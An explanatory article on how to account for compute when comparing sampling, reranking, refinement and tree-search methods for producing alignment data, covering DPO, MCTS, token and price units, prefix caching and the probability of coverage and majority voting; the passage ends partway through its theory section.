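# Compute accounting when comparing search and sampling methods for alignment data

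## How alignment data is made by sampling, reranking, refinement and search

Developers use alignment data to train a language model to behave as they intend, for instance to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. People can write this data by hand, but language models now generate much of it. One model, called the policy model, writes many candidate answers to a prompt, and another procedure selects, ranks, revises or searches over them. These procedures differ widely in how much text they generate and process. Compute accounting means recording the compute each method uses, so that researchers can compare methods at equal compute. Researchers often report that an elaborate procedure such as tree search outperforms plain repeated sampling, but it is often unclear how much of the advantage would remain if both used the same amount of compute.

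All these procedures rely on the randomness of language models. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different answers, and one may be better.

### The data and how training uses it

The simplest kind of alignment data is the demonstration, a prompt with an answer worth imitating. It doesn't directly show the model what to avoid. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to assign a higher probability to each token of the demonstration, given the tokens before it. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as the negative sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

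A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as better. In the older way of using pairs, developers first fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score that represents human or rule-based preference, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy model to produce answers that score highly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both stages. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy model on the pairs themselves. It takes as an answer's implicit reward the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes that answer than it did before training, and it raises this reward for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is

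$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. For any answer y, p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to it after the prompt, and p_0(y) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. Each update weights a pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it. A pair that the model already ranks firmly in the right order has almost no effect, so two datasets with equally many correct pairs can differ a good deal in worth.

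Developers can also label the steps of an answer. A step-level pair has a shared beginning and two alternative next steps, and developers can train on it with DPO by treating the beginning as part of the prompt. Developers use labels on single steps to train a scorer for unfinished answers, usually called a process reward model. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one labelling rule, from the system ReST-MCTS*. In a correct solution of K steps, the partial solution that ends at step k gets the value k/K.

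Reinforcement learning trains on rollouts, each of which is one complete attempt by the policy model together with its score. Training makes high-scoring attempts more probable and usually penalizes drifting from the starting model. Because the attempts come from the current model, sampling must continue throughout training. The basic form of DPO instead trains on a fixed dataset, so it uses nearly all of its sampling compute before training begins.

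### Four families of methods on one prompt

Suppose a user writes that a painkiller's label permits at most two tablets in any four hours and at most eight in a day. The user took two at noon and two at 4 p.m., and asks how many more are safe before midnight. The right answer is two, no earlier than 8 p.m. A tempting wrong answer is four, the daily limit minus the tablets already taken.

In independent sampling, the policy model answers the prompt several times, say eight, and no answer depends on another. Suppose five answers end in "two", two in "four" and one in "none". Developers then have a choice of filters:

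- Rejection sampling runs a verifier, meaning any program or model that judges whether an answer is acceptable, and keeps everything that passes. Here that gives five demonstrations.
- Best-of-N (here N is 8) has a reward model score all the answers and keeps the highest scored.
- Self-consistency returns the final answer that occurs most often, "two". It needs no scorer, but it does need answers that a program can count, and a letter of condolence has no final answer to count.

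A passing answer and a failing one together make a preference pair. The eight draws can all run at the same time.

Reranking orders finished candidates. The simplest form, used in best-of-N, gives each answer one score. A more compute-intensive form has a judge compare every pair of answers, which takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. The judge may be a reward model, a verifier or the policy model itself. LLaMA-Berry, one of the systems that Wei and colleagues cover, uses a small model fine-tuned for pairwise comparison and records the wins and losses in a table. Reranking can only return one of the existing candidates, so if all eight are wrong, the answer it returns will be wrong too.

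Refinement can produce an answer that was not among the original candidates. Say the first draft ends in "four". A second call prompts the model to criticise the draft, and the resulting criticism is that the draft ignored the four-hour rule. A third call receives the prompt, the draft and the criticism, and rewrites the answer. The cycle can repeat, but it can also turn a correct draft into a wrong one, so a refinement method needs a rule for when to stop or which version to keep. The calls must run one after another, and each typically processes the earlier text again.

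Tree search works on partial answers. In the painkiller case, one possible first step is "eight minus four leaves four" and another is "the earliest time for the next dose is eight in the evening". If the scorer rates the first as a bad start, the program can drop it and save the compute needed to finish it, while several continuations can share the second, which is a good start. Beam search is a simple form of tree search. Wei and colleagues describe its use in Tree-of-Thoughts, an early tree-search system. The language model generates several next steps from each partial answer and scores the results, and the program keeps a fixed number of the best at each depth.

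These families overlap. In LLaMA-Berry and a related system, MCTSr, every node of the tree is a complete answer and every edge is a rewrite, so both systems use tree search to organise refinement. A comparison between "search" and "refinement" may therefore depend on what the program stores at a node.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) came out of computer Go in 2006. Unlike beam search, it can return to a branch that it had neglected. Each iteration has four phases, here with a language model supplying the moves:

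1. Selection. Starting from the root, which holds the bare prompt, the program moves down the tree and at each node takes the most promising child, until it reaches a leaf.
2. Expansion. The policy model samples one or more next steps from that leaf, and the program adds them to the tree as new nodes.
3. Simulation. The policy model continues from a new node to a finished answer, and a verifier or reward model scores it. Some versions replace this phase with a direct estimate of the new node's value, and *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, accordingly uses the name "evaluation". Many papers call the simulated completions rollouts, the same word that reinforcement learning uses for its scored attempts.
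4. Backpropagation. The program passes the score back up the path to the root, updates the average score of every node on it and adds one to each visit count.

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout. Only the averages and counts in the tree change.

"Most promising" needs a definition, because a branch with a poor average after two visits may simply have had bad luck. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, borrowed a rule for gambling machines with unknown payoffs and named the result UCT, for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. At each node the program picks the child j with the largest value of

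$$\bar{X}_j + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here X̄_j is the average score of the answers that passed through child j, n_j is the number of visits to that child, n is the number of visits to its parent, and C_p is a positive constant. The average favours branches that have scored well so far (exploitation). The square root shrinks as a branch is visited more, so it favours branches with few visits (exploration).

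Suppose 2C_p is 1 and the parent has had ten visits. The bad step, "eight minus four leaves four", has had eight visits, and half of its completions recovered and reached the right answer, so its average is 0.5. The good step, about the next dose, has had two visits, and both completions went wrong through a later mistake, so its average is 0. The formula gives 1.04 for the bad step and 1.07 for the good one, so the search returns to the good step despite its lower average. Versions for language models often use a variant, PUCT, which multiplies the exploration term by the policy model's probability for the step, so that likely steps get earlier visits.

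Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, in problems of bounded length with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of iterations grows. This guarantee has two limits for alignment data. The proof takes the reward as given, so a search with a faulty reward model moves toward whatever that model scores highest. The guarantee also concerns the long run, whereas Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 simulations as typical for mathematics and logic problems.

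Kocsis and Szepesvári also observed that the method loses its advantage over unselective sampling when the search rarely reaches the same state twice. Free text is an extreme case, since a model rarely writes the same long sentence twice. Programs work around this by sampling a few next steps at each node and choosing among them, so the number of children per node becomes a setting that affects both compute and quality.

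MCTS is iterative, so the user sets the compute budget. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call MCTS an "anytime" algorithm because it can stop after any number of iterations, or when time runs out, and report the best action found so far. Any figure for the compute MCTS uses on a prompt therefore applies only to a particular setting.

The finished tree contains more than one answer. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) takes a parent node at each depth and pairs its children with the highest and lowest estimated values, so a tree T steps deep gives T step-level pairs for DPO.

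### Why the budget confounds the comparison

Refinement with three rounds writes one draft, three criticisms and three rewrites. If each of these seven texts is about as long as an answer, the method writes about seven times as much text as answering once. If the share of correct answers rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the rise could come from either the procedure or the larger budget, because the experiment changed both.

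The fair comparison is with repeated sampling on the same compute budget, which here means about seven independent answers and a filter. If each answer had an independent 40 per cent chance of being right, at least one of the seven would be right 97 per cent of the time, and a perfect verifier would find it. Real prompts vary in difficulty and real scorers make mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps below 70 per cent, but a comparison with a single answer can't show whether it is.

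A comparison is compute-matched when both methods use the same amount of a stated resource. The resource has to be stated because methods matched on tokens may still differ in model calls, arithmetic operations, money or time. The methods also need the same scorer. If the tree search uses a trained reward model and the sampling baseline uses only a majority vote, any gain may come from the reward model rather than the search. Xie and colleagues controlled for both compute and scorer in one of their baselines. They sampled whole answers, applied the same self-evaluation and correctness check as in their tree search, and chose the number of samples to keep the compute budget comparable.

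Such care is not standard. Wei and colleagues judged that it was too late to make a fair, compute-normalised comparison of the published tree-search papers. Many papers don't report how many tokens their reward models used. The hardware ranges from clusters to consumer graphics cards, and the baseline models range from about 7 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. They think a proper ranking would require running all the methods again.

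### Serving an answer and producing a dataset

Wei and colleagues divide the uses of MCTS in language models into two groups. The search can improve an output at inference time, or it can generate data that is later used to update the model's parameters. A method that finds better answers may also produce better training data, but there are several reasons it might not.

When a method samples eight drafts to give a user one answer, the other seven have no further use. A dataset can use some of them, since a wrong answer can be the rejected half of a preference pair and a failed branch can become a step label. The relevant measure for a dataset is therefore yield, the number of usable training examples per unit of budget, and ranking methods by yield may give a different order than ranking them by accuracy.

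Developers who produce data also often already know the right answer. Xie and colleagues put an example answer into the prompt with which the model evaluated its own steps, and found that this was crucial for reliable scores. A deployed assistant doesn't have such an answer, so it may not be able to use a filter that works very well offline.

A user has to wait for every round of refinement, but an offline job can process thousands of prompts in parallel, so a slow sequence of calls for one prompt may matter little. The offline job can also reallocate its budget, for example by sampling one answer to each of eight thousand prompts instead of eight answers to each of one thousand.

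The content of the answer also matters. A model could reach "two" in the painkiller case by halving the wrong answer, four. The user would get the right number, but supervised fine-tuning on that text would make the bad step more probable. It may also matter how much the text differs from the model's ordinary output. The standard DPO procedure samples its pairs from the reference model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred answers to reduce its mismatch with the missing model. Answers produced by search or several rewrites are no longer ordinary samples from the policy model, and it is hard to say in advance whether this makes them more or less useful for training.

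The direct test is to produce two datasets with equal compute, train a copy of the same model on each, and compare the trained models. This takes far more work than counting correct answers, and the result still depends on the model, the prompts and the training method.

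## How one run is priced in tokens, calls, operations, money and time

The resources used by a run of refinement or tree search can be measured in several units. A developer who buys answers from a provider pays per token, one who rents chips pays by the hour, and a user has to wait for the result. Two methods can match in one unit and differ severalfold in another, largely because a language model processes input text far more efficiently than it generates output.

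### Reading and writing

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) divides a language model call into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, since all of its tokens are already available. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the model because it depends on the tokens before it.

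A model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether it is reading or writing. Every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 16 billion FLOPs.

In prefill, the chip fetches the model's parameters, or weights, from memory once for all the tokens in the prompt, but in decoding it has to fetch them again every time it adds one token to each answer. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts decoding at only about two operations per byte of weights. A data-centre chip could do far more in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so most of its arithmetic units are idle. For Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decoding moves roughly 100 times more data per operation than prefill.

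Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from memory to its arithmetic units. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which deals with ordinary processors, gives the time per written token as

$$\tau \approx \frac{\text{bytes of all weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes about 27 milliseconds to generate each token on a machine that moves 300 gigabytes per second, about the bandwidth of NVIDIA's RTX Spark platform for laptops and small desktops. At that rate, a 600-token answer takes about 16 seconds.

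One fetch of the weights can also serve many answers. If the machine generates 16 answers in parallel, it fetches the weights once per step and uses them for 16 tokens, so the batch may take little longer than a single answer. This stops working when the KV cache gets too big. The cache holds the keys and values, which are intermediate results that the attention mechanism needs from every earlier token, and each answer has its own. Pope and colleagues give the example of a model with over 500 billion parameters that works on 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its KV cache fills 3 terabytes, three times the size of the weights.

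Prefill uses the chip much more efficiently than decoding does. Pope and colleagues reached 76 per cent of the hardware's theoretical peak when processing input in large batches on the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. Prices show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists 10 and 50 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. For both models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

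### The prefix cache

The keys and values for a piece of text depend only on that text and whatever comes before it, so two calls that begin with the same tokens can share the stored keys and values for those tokens. A server that keeps them after a call finishes has a prefix cache.

*SGLang* (2023) describes a serving system that keeps them in a radix tree, in which each edge holds a run of tokens and texts branch where they first differ. A new call follows the tree along its longest match, and the system processes only the remaining tokens. When memory fills up, the system deletes the least recently used leaf first, so shared beginnings tend to last longest. Running calls compete with the cache for the same memory, and a large enough batch can push out everything stored. The measure of success is the hit rate:

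$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{cached prompt tokens}}{\text{all prompt tokens}}$$

The order of the calls affects the cache hit rate. The SGLang paper proves that, for a batch of calls known in advance, visiting the radix tree depth first gives the best possible hit rate, provided the cache can hold the longest call. An offline job that samples independent answers can use this order because all its prompts are available at the start. A tree search can't order all its calls in advance because later calls depend on earlier scores.

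Without a prefix cache, a branching program processes the shared text again in every branch. According to *RKSC* (2026), the attention computation then grows with Bn², where B is the number of branches and n is the length of the shared prompt.

Tree search and independent sampling both repeat their prefixes exactly, so caching helps them a lot. It helps refinement less, because reuse stops at the first token that differs, as *Context Language Models* (2026) explains. If each call in a refinement loop begins with the user's question followed by the latest draft, the second round matches the first only through the end of the question. If the critique and rewrite prompts instead open with different instructions, they share no prefix. Prompt layout can therefore change the cost of an otherwise identical refinement method.

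Commercial services charge much less for cached tokens than for ordinary input. Anthropic charges 0.20 dollars per million cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. OpenAI charges 1 dollar per million for GPT-6 Astra, a tenth of the ordinary price, plus 12.50 dollars per million tokens to write text to a 30-minute cache. On a developer's own server, cached text still takes up memory, and the model must still attend to it for every token it writes.

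### Cost units and their blind spots

The simplest unit is the number of output tokens, n_O. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a test of models on school examinations, argues for this unit because each output token takes one pass through the model and is billed as one unit, and the count includes hidden reasoning. Models split text into tokens differently, but on identical inputs the counts differed by less than 9 per cent, whereas differences in reasoning style produced gaps of about five times. The argument is good when every method makes one call per question, but output tokens leave out all reading, so they understate the compute used by any method that rereads long drafts or partial answers.

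Total tokens include the reading:

$$t = n_I + n_O$$

where n_I is the number of input tokens. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compare tokens, queries and money as budgets for reasoning methods, and recommend tokens as the most complete of them. One of their reasons was that many providers charged the same for input and output. With output at five times the price of input, that reason has weakened. Total tokens now overstate the cost of methods that mostly read, especially when a cache already holds most of what they read.

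The number of calls is convenient for planning because developers can often fix it before a run starts. Wang and colleagues count several samples from one prompt as separate queries, even if the program requests them together. Calls vary in length, however, so methods that make the same number of calls can differ in cost. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) compares methods for carrying a user's revision through a document, at five calls each. With GPT models, the methods cost about the same. With Qwen models, a method that samples candidates and then has the model select one tended to cost more than the others, at 5.7 to 7.5 times the baseline. When the researchers gave the other methods extra calls until the costs matched, the ranking stayed largely the same, so the equal-call comparison was not misleading in this case, despite the unequal costs.

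Price is a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O$$

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's rates for input and output. If a program requests several samples from one prompt in parallel, they count the input once. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) adds a term for the cache and measures everything in units of one uncached input token:

$$c = (n_I - n_{\text{cache}}) + r_c\, n_{\text{cache}} + r_o\, n_O$$

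Here n_cache is the number of cached input tokens, and r_c and r_o are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to an uncached input token. The output ratio r_o is 10/3 for the GLM model in that study, 3 for DeepSeek and about 3.1 for Qwen. The cache ratio r_c ranges from about 0.03 for DeepSeek to 0.2 for GLM. Methods matched on price with one provider can therefore differ in price with another. The match can also fail when prices change over time. Google, for example, lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 0.75 dollars per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and 1.50 dollars from January 2027. The same tokens can also have two prices on the same day, as with Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which costs double and runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

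FLOPs measure the arithmetic:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2P\,(n_I + n_O) + \text{attention}$$

In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, P counts the active ones. The attention term grows with the length of the context because each token attends to all earlier ones. Pope and colleagues note that for large models this term is often small enough to ignore. With a prefix cache, the first term counts only the tokens that the model newly processes. FLOPs are attractive for publication because they don't depend on the provider or the chip, but they leave out memory traffic and whether the operations can run in parallel. *The Framework Tax* (2023) warns that they often fail to predict real speed.

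Accelerator-hours are the number of chips a run uses multiplied by the hours it occupies them. They include idle time and memory traffic, so they come closest to what a developer with rented hardware pays. They also depend on the type of chip, the batch size and the quality of the code, so a badly programmed tree search looks like an expensive method. Timers can also miss part of a run. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) audited its own timers and found that, for the tree runs, they had covered generation at the root but left out later work on the branches, so the tree's smaller recorded time was not evidence that it took less time.

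Latency is the time until one prompt is finished. For a method whose stages must follow one another, it is roughly

$$\text{latency} \approx \sum_{\text{stages}} \left(t_{\text{prefill}} + n_{\text{step}}\,\tau\right)$$

where t_prefill is the time to read the stage's prompt, n_step is the length of the longest text written in that stage, and τ is the time per token. Parallel calls count as one stage. Latency leaves out how many chips worked at the same time. Throughput, the amount of finished work per unit of time, doesn't have this gap if the hardware stays fixed, and it usually matters more for a dataset. The two can pull against each other. Small batches give each answer sooner, but Pope and colleagues point out that they use the chips less well and so cost more chip-seconds per token.

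### One example in every unit

In this example, the prompt has 200 tokens, each answer 600 and each critique 200. In refinement, the input to each critique call is the prompt and the current draft (800 tokens), and the input to each rewriting call also includes the critique (1,000 tokens). A three-round run makes 7 calls, including one for the first draft. Together they use 200 + 3 × 800 + 3 × 1,000 = 5,600 input tokens and generate 3,000 output tokens.

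The tree in this example is a beam search that builds its answers in four layers of 150 tokens each. The program samples 16 candidates for the first layer, scores them, keeps the top 4 and samples 4 children from each, which gives the next 16. Each candidate takes its own call, with 200 input tokens in the first layer, then 350, 500 and 650 as the partial answers get longer.

Prices use the Claude Fable 5.2 rates. For the rows with a cache, we assume that the cache holds every prefix an earlier call has read and that storing text costs nothing extra. The fourth column gives the number of independent answers the refinement budget would buy, rounded down.

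| Unit | One answer | Refinement, three rounds | Independent answers for the refinement budget | Tree | 16 independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 600 | 3,000 | 5 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Calls | 1 | 7 | 7 | 64 | 16 |
| Input tokens, no cache | 200 | 5,600 | – | 27,200 | 3,200 |
| Total tokens, no cache | 800 | 8,600 | 10 | 36,800 | 12,800 |
| Newly processed tokens, with cache | 800 | 5,600 | 9 | 11,600 | 9,800 |
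| Price, no cache | $0.026 | $0.165 | 6 | $0.602 | $0.410 |
| Price, with cache | $0.026 | $0.141 | 5 | $0.405 | $0.386 |
| Scorings | 1 | none | – | 64 | 16 |
| Tokens written in sequence | 600 | 3,000 | As many as the hardware runs in parallel | 600 | 600 |

The fair baseline for refinement is therefore between 5 and 10 independent answers, before accounting for latency. The choice of baseline within that range can decide a comparison. On a hard prompt where each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being right, five independent answers include a correct one 41 per cent of the time, and ten do so 65 per cent of the time. If refinement reached 50 per cent, it would beat the baseline matched on output tokens but might lose to the one matched on total tokens, depending on how well a scorer could pick out the correct answer. The baseline also depends on the provider, since at DeepSeek's output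 ratio of 3, the refinement budget without a cache buys 7 answers instead of 6.

Refinement does worst on latency. It writes 3,000 tokens one after another, which takes about 80 seconds on the 300-gigabyte machine described above, against 16 seconds for one answer. If the hardware can write a hundred answers side by side, it could finish five such batches in those 80 seconds, so refinement has to compete with about 500 answers.

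The tree generates exactly as many tokens as 16 independent answers, so a paper that reported only output tokens could fairly call the two matched. Without a cache, however, the tree processes more than eight times as much input, and it also takes four times as many calls and scorings. Its total of 36,800 tokens would be enough for 46 independent answers. A cache removes most of the extra input processing and cuts the tree's extra price from 47 to 5 per cent. The hit rate is 93 per cent for the tree, 94 per cent for independent sampling and 54 per cent for refinement. SGLang also caches the results for text the model has generated, so on such a server the tree may need to process hardly any input beyond the original 200 tokens.

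Billing rules can matter as much as the cache. Suppose the program asks for several samples in one request and the provider charges for the shared prompt once. The tree then takes 13 requests and 6,200 billed input tokens, while the 16 independent answers take one request and 200 billed tokens.

### When the measures contradict one another

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers tend to assume that cost measures rise and fall together and to report only one or two of them, which may unintentionally misrepresent a model's efficiency. Its evidence comes from comparing model architectures. The Universal Transformer uses the same parameters in every layer, so it compares well by parameter count but poorly by FLOPs. The Switch Transformer has many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it compares poorly by parameter count but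 well by FLOPs.

Their experiment on image models is closer to the choice between refinement and sampling. They enlarged a vision transformer either by adding layers, which must run in sequence, or by widening the layers, which adds work that can run in parallel. A 48-layer model and a wide one had similar parameter counts and FLOPs, and the deep model was clearly the better choice by those measures. The wide model was not necessarily worse when they were compared by time per image. Similarly, refinement adds sequential work, while independent sampling adds parallel work.

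The measures can disagree even when the model is fixed. In the worked example, the model never changes, but the measures still disagree by a factor of two for refinement and by more for the tree, because of rereading and the order of the calls. This answers most of the doubt about whether the argument carries over to sampling methods. The doubt arises because Dehghani and colleagues also find that most measures agree when the models come from one family, and a comparison of sampling methods usually keeps the policy model fixed.

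Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure, plotting quality against each as a curve, and limiting claims of efficiency to the setup tested. They also warn that matching compute can severely weaken one of the methods being compared. In one published comparison, researchers shrank the baseline model to 20 million parameters to match the compute of a new model with 425 million. Researchers studying sampling run a similar risk if they limit a tree search to two or three candidates per layer to match a small sampling budget, because the search then has almost nothing to choose from.

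Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, show how one missing cost can overturn a conclusion. Earlier work on test-time scaling, the practice of spending more compute on each question after training, had mostly counted FLOPs. On that count, the cheapest way to high accuracy was often to draw many samples from a small model. Sadhukhan and colleagues added memory traffic. For N answers of L_out tokens to a prompt of L_in tokens, their cost in "equivalent FLOPs" is

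$$\text{eFLOPs} = C_{\text{comp}} + I \cdot C_{\text{mem}}$$

$$C_{\text{comp}} = 2PNL_{\text{out}} + 2rNL_{\text{in}}L_{\text{out}}D + rNL_{\text{out}}^2D$$

$$C_{\text{mem}} = 2L_{\text{in}}L_{\text{out}}D + NL_{\text{out}}^2D$$

D is the size of the KV cache per token, r is a constant that depends on the model's attention design, and I is the ratio of the chip's arithmetic capacity to its memory bandwidth. The squared terms appear because each new token attends to all the tokens before it. The prompt's term in C_mem has no N because all N answers share the prompt's cache. The formula leaves out the fetching of weights, on the assumption that large batches make it very small per token.

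The correction puts small models at the greatest disadvantage, because the KV cache shrinks much more slowly than the weights as models get smaller. The weights of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model take up 1.2 gigabytes, but its KV cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. The 32-billion-parameter model needs only 8 gigabytes of cache for the same text. By the parameter-based count, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model use about the same budget as 24,000 tokens from a 4-billion-parameter one. When attention and memory traffic dominate, that budget covers only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model.

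Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, on competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, extra compute was best used to run a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only after that for longer reasoning or more samples. For a second model family, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion.

They measured the accuracies but calculated the costs from the specifications of one chip, NVIDIA's B200. Their best-of-N also assumed a perfect selector, counting a problem as solved if any sample was right. They acknowledge that fetching weights can dominate the cost on a local machine with little memory, and that smaller models may be the better choice there. The effect should also be weaker for short alignment data. When answers are much longer than the prompt, the ratio of attention costs to parameter costs grows in proportion to answer length, so the ratio at 600 tokens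 is about a thirteenth of the ratio at 8,000.

The formula also omits the 2P operations per input token in prefill. The omission hardly matters for one short prompt and a long chain of reasoning. It would matter for refinement or an uncached tree, where most tokens are input, so anyone applying the formula to those methods should add a term for prefill.

Memory traffic also affects the comparison between search methods. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ETS* that parallel samples share each fetch of the weights, whereas successive refinements of one answer need new fetches every round. Their measurements confirm that tree searches with similar FLOPs and numbers of calls can also differ in running time, because their branches share different amounts of KV cache. A search that keeps very different branches has to store more cache. If the cache doesn't fit in memory, the server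 has to split the batch into successive parts and fetch the weights again for each, or delete earlier steps and recompute them later.

### Costs that often go unrecorded

A cost formula can include only the usage that was logged. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of workflow planning, gives a fuller count by summing input and output tokens over all recorded calls for generating candidates, expanding the search and combining the results. With GPT-4o-mini, its four procedures each used roughly 240,000 tokens per task, within about 2 per cent of one another. With a Qwen model, one tree search used about 285,000 tokens and the baseline used 263,000, and the paper describes that comparison as budget-calibrated, not exactly matched. Many comparisons leave out one or more of the following costs.

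- Calls to reward models and judges. In the worked example, the scorer reads 36,800 tokens for the tree and 12,800 for the independent answers if it has no cache. With a reward model as large as the policy model, scoring would double the FLOPs of either method. A judge that writes out its reasoning costs more still.
- Discarded branches. The tree writes 64 pieces of text, and a single finished answer contains only 4 of them. A token count taken from the final answers would miss at least the 12 candidates dropped at each of the first three layers.
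- Failed prompts and failed calls. If 30 per cent of prompts yield no acceptable answer, each usable example costs 43 per cent more than the average prompt. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), which has models convert charts into text before answering questions about them, charges failed conversions to the total even when no answer follows.
- Hyperparameter tuning. A tree search has a width, a depth, a step length and a pruning rule to set, and best-of-N has little more than N and the sampling temperature. Trial runs rarely appear in the published budget. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, a study of language-model decisions for robots, is unusually open about this: the released files cover 250,581 model calls, and development took at least 10,257 more.
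- Training the verifier. A training cost of V adds V/M to each prompt when M prompts use the verifier. This is negligible for a scorer that serves millions of prompts, but it can be the largest item for one trained on a new domain and used once. The labels may themselves come from thousands of sampled solutions, which belong in V.
- Hidden reasoning tokens. Many current models reason before they answer, and providers bill this text as output even when they don't show it. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. A call that reaches its token limit too early can cost money and return no visible answer at all.

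Two runs whose output token counts seemed to match exactly can differ once hidden reasoning is included. If each call in the worked example reasons for 1,000 tokens before it writes, the 16 independent answers take 25,600 output tokens and the tree takes 73,600, because it makes four times as many calls. Logs don't always contain the information needed to correct for this afterwards. One of the three model services that Derner used did not report reasoning tokens separately, and token counts reported by providers can be unreliable in other ways.

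## What theory predicts about extra samples, imperfect scorers and correlated branches

Once the unit of compute determines how many independent answers a search is compared with, probability theory can roughly predict how good those answers will be. The prediction depends heavily on how the developer picks among them.

### The baseline as a curve

Suppose each answer to a prompt is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k answers are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

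$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Coverage, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer independently has a probability of 0.05 of being correct, coverage is 0.19 for 4 answers, 0.56 for 16, 0.81 for 32 and 0.96 for 64. A search that solves 60 per cent of such prompts therefore does better than 16 independent answers but worse than 32.

The same formula gives a break-even point. If a search costs c times as much per finished answer, it can finish only k/c answers on the same budget. To tie, it has to raise the success rate of each answer from p to

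$$p' = 1-(1-p)^c$$

The number of answers drops out, so the threshold is the same at every budget. At p = 0.05, a search that uses twice as much compute needs a success rate of 0.0975 per answer. Without a cache, the tree in the earlier worked example used 2.9 times as many total tokens as 16 independent answers, so it would need 0.137. With a cache, it cost only 5 per cent more than those answers, so 0.052 would be enough. Both thresholds are too low because they assume that the tree's finished answers are independent.

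The threshold also depends on the kind of data the developer is collecting. Coverage counts prompts with at least one right answer. A developer who keeps every right answer as a demonstration expects kp of them, so a search that uses twice the compute per answer has to raise p from 0.05 to 0.10 to match sampling. A preference pair needs one right and one wrong answer, which k answers include with probability 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. For 16 answers this is 0.56 at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, so on easy prompts a better search can produce fewer pairs.

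Real prompts differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with k, while the average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, when enough of them have very low success rates. Suppose the success rate is 0.4 for half the prompts and 0.005 for the other half. The average is about 0.2, which would imply 97 per cent coverage from 16 answers. Actual coverage is 54 per cent, because 16 answers rarely solve a hard prompt. A developer therefore has to measure the curve and can't compute the baseline from an average success rate.

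### When majority voting converges to the wrong answer

Coverage is useful only if something can recognise the right answer. Self-consistency relies on a vote instead. Wang and colleagues model the votes as draws that are each right with probability p. When there are only two possible answers, the chance of a right majority goes to 1 if p is above 0.5 and to 0 if it is below, and it moves slowly when p is close to 0.5:

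| Votes | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With more than two possible answers, the most probable one wins the vote in the long run. A right answer that the model gives only 30 per cent of the time will therefore win if every wrong answer is rarer than that. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the error then falls exponentially with the number of votes. If a wrong answer is the most probable, more votes make the wrong result more stable for the same reason.

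According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of votes needed is on the order of 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. By the paper's formula, about 67 votes are enough for 95 per cent confidence when the gap is 0.3, and about 600 when it is 0.1. Most developers would sample far fewer than 600 answers for one prompt.

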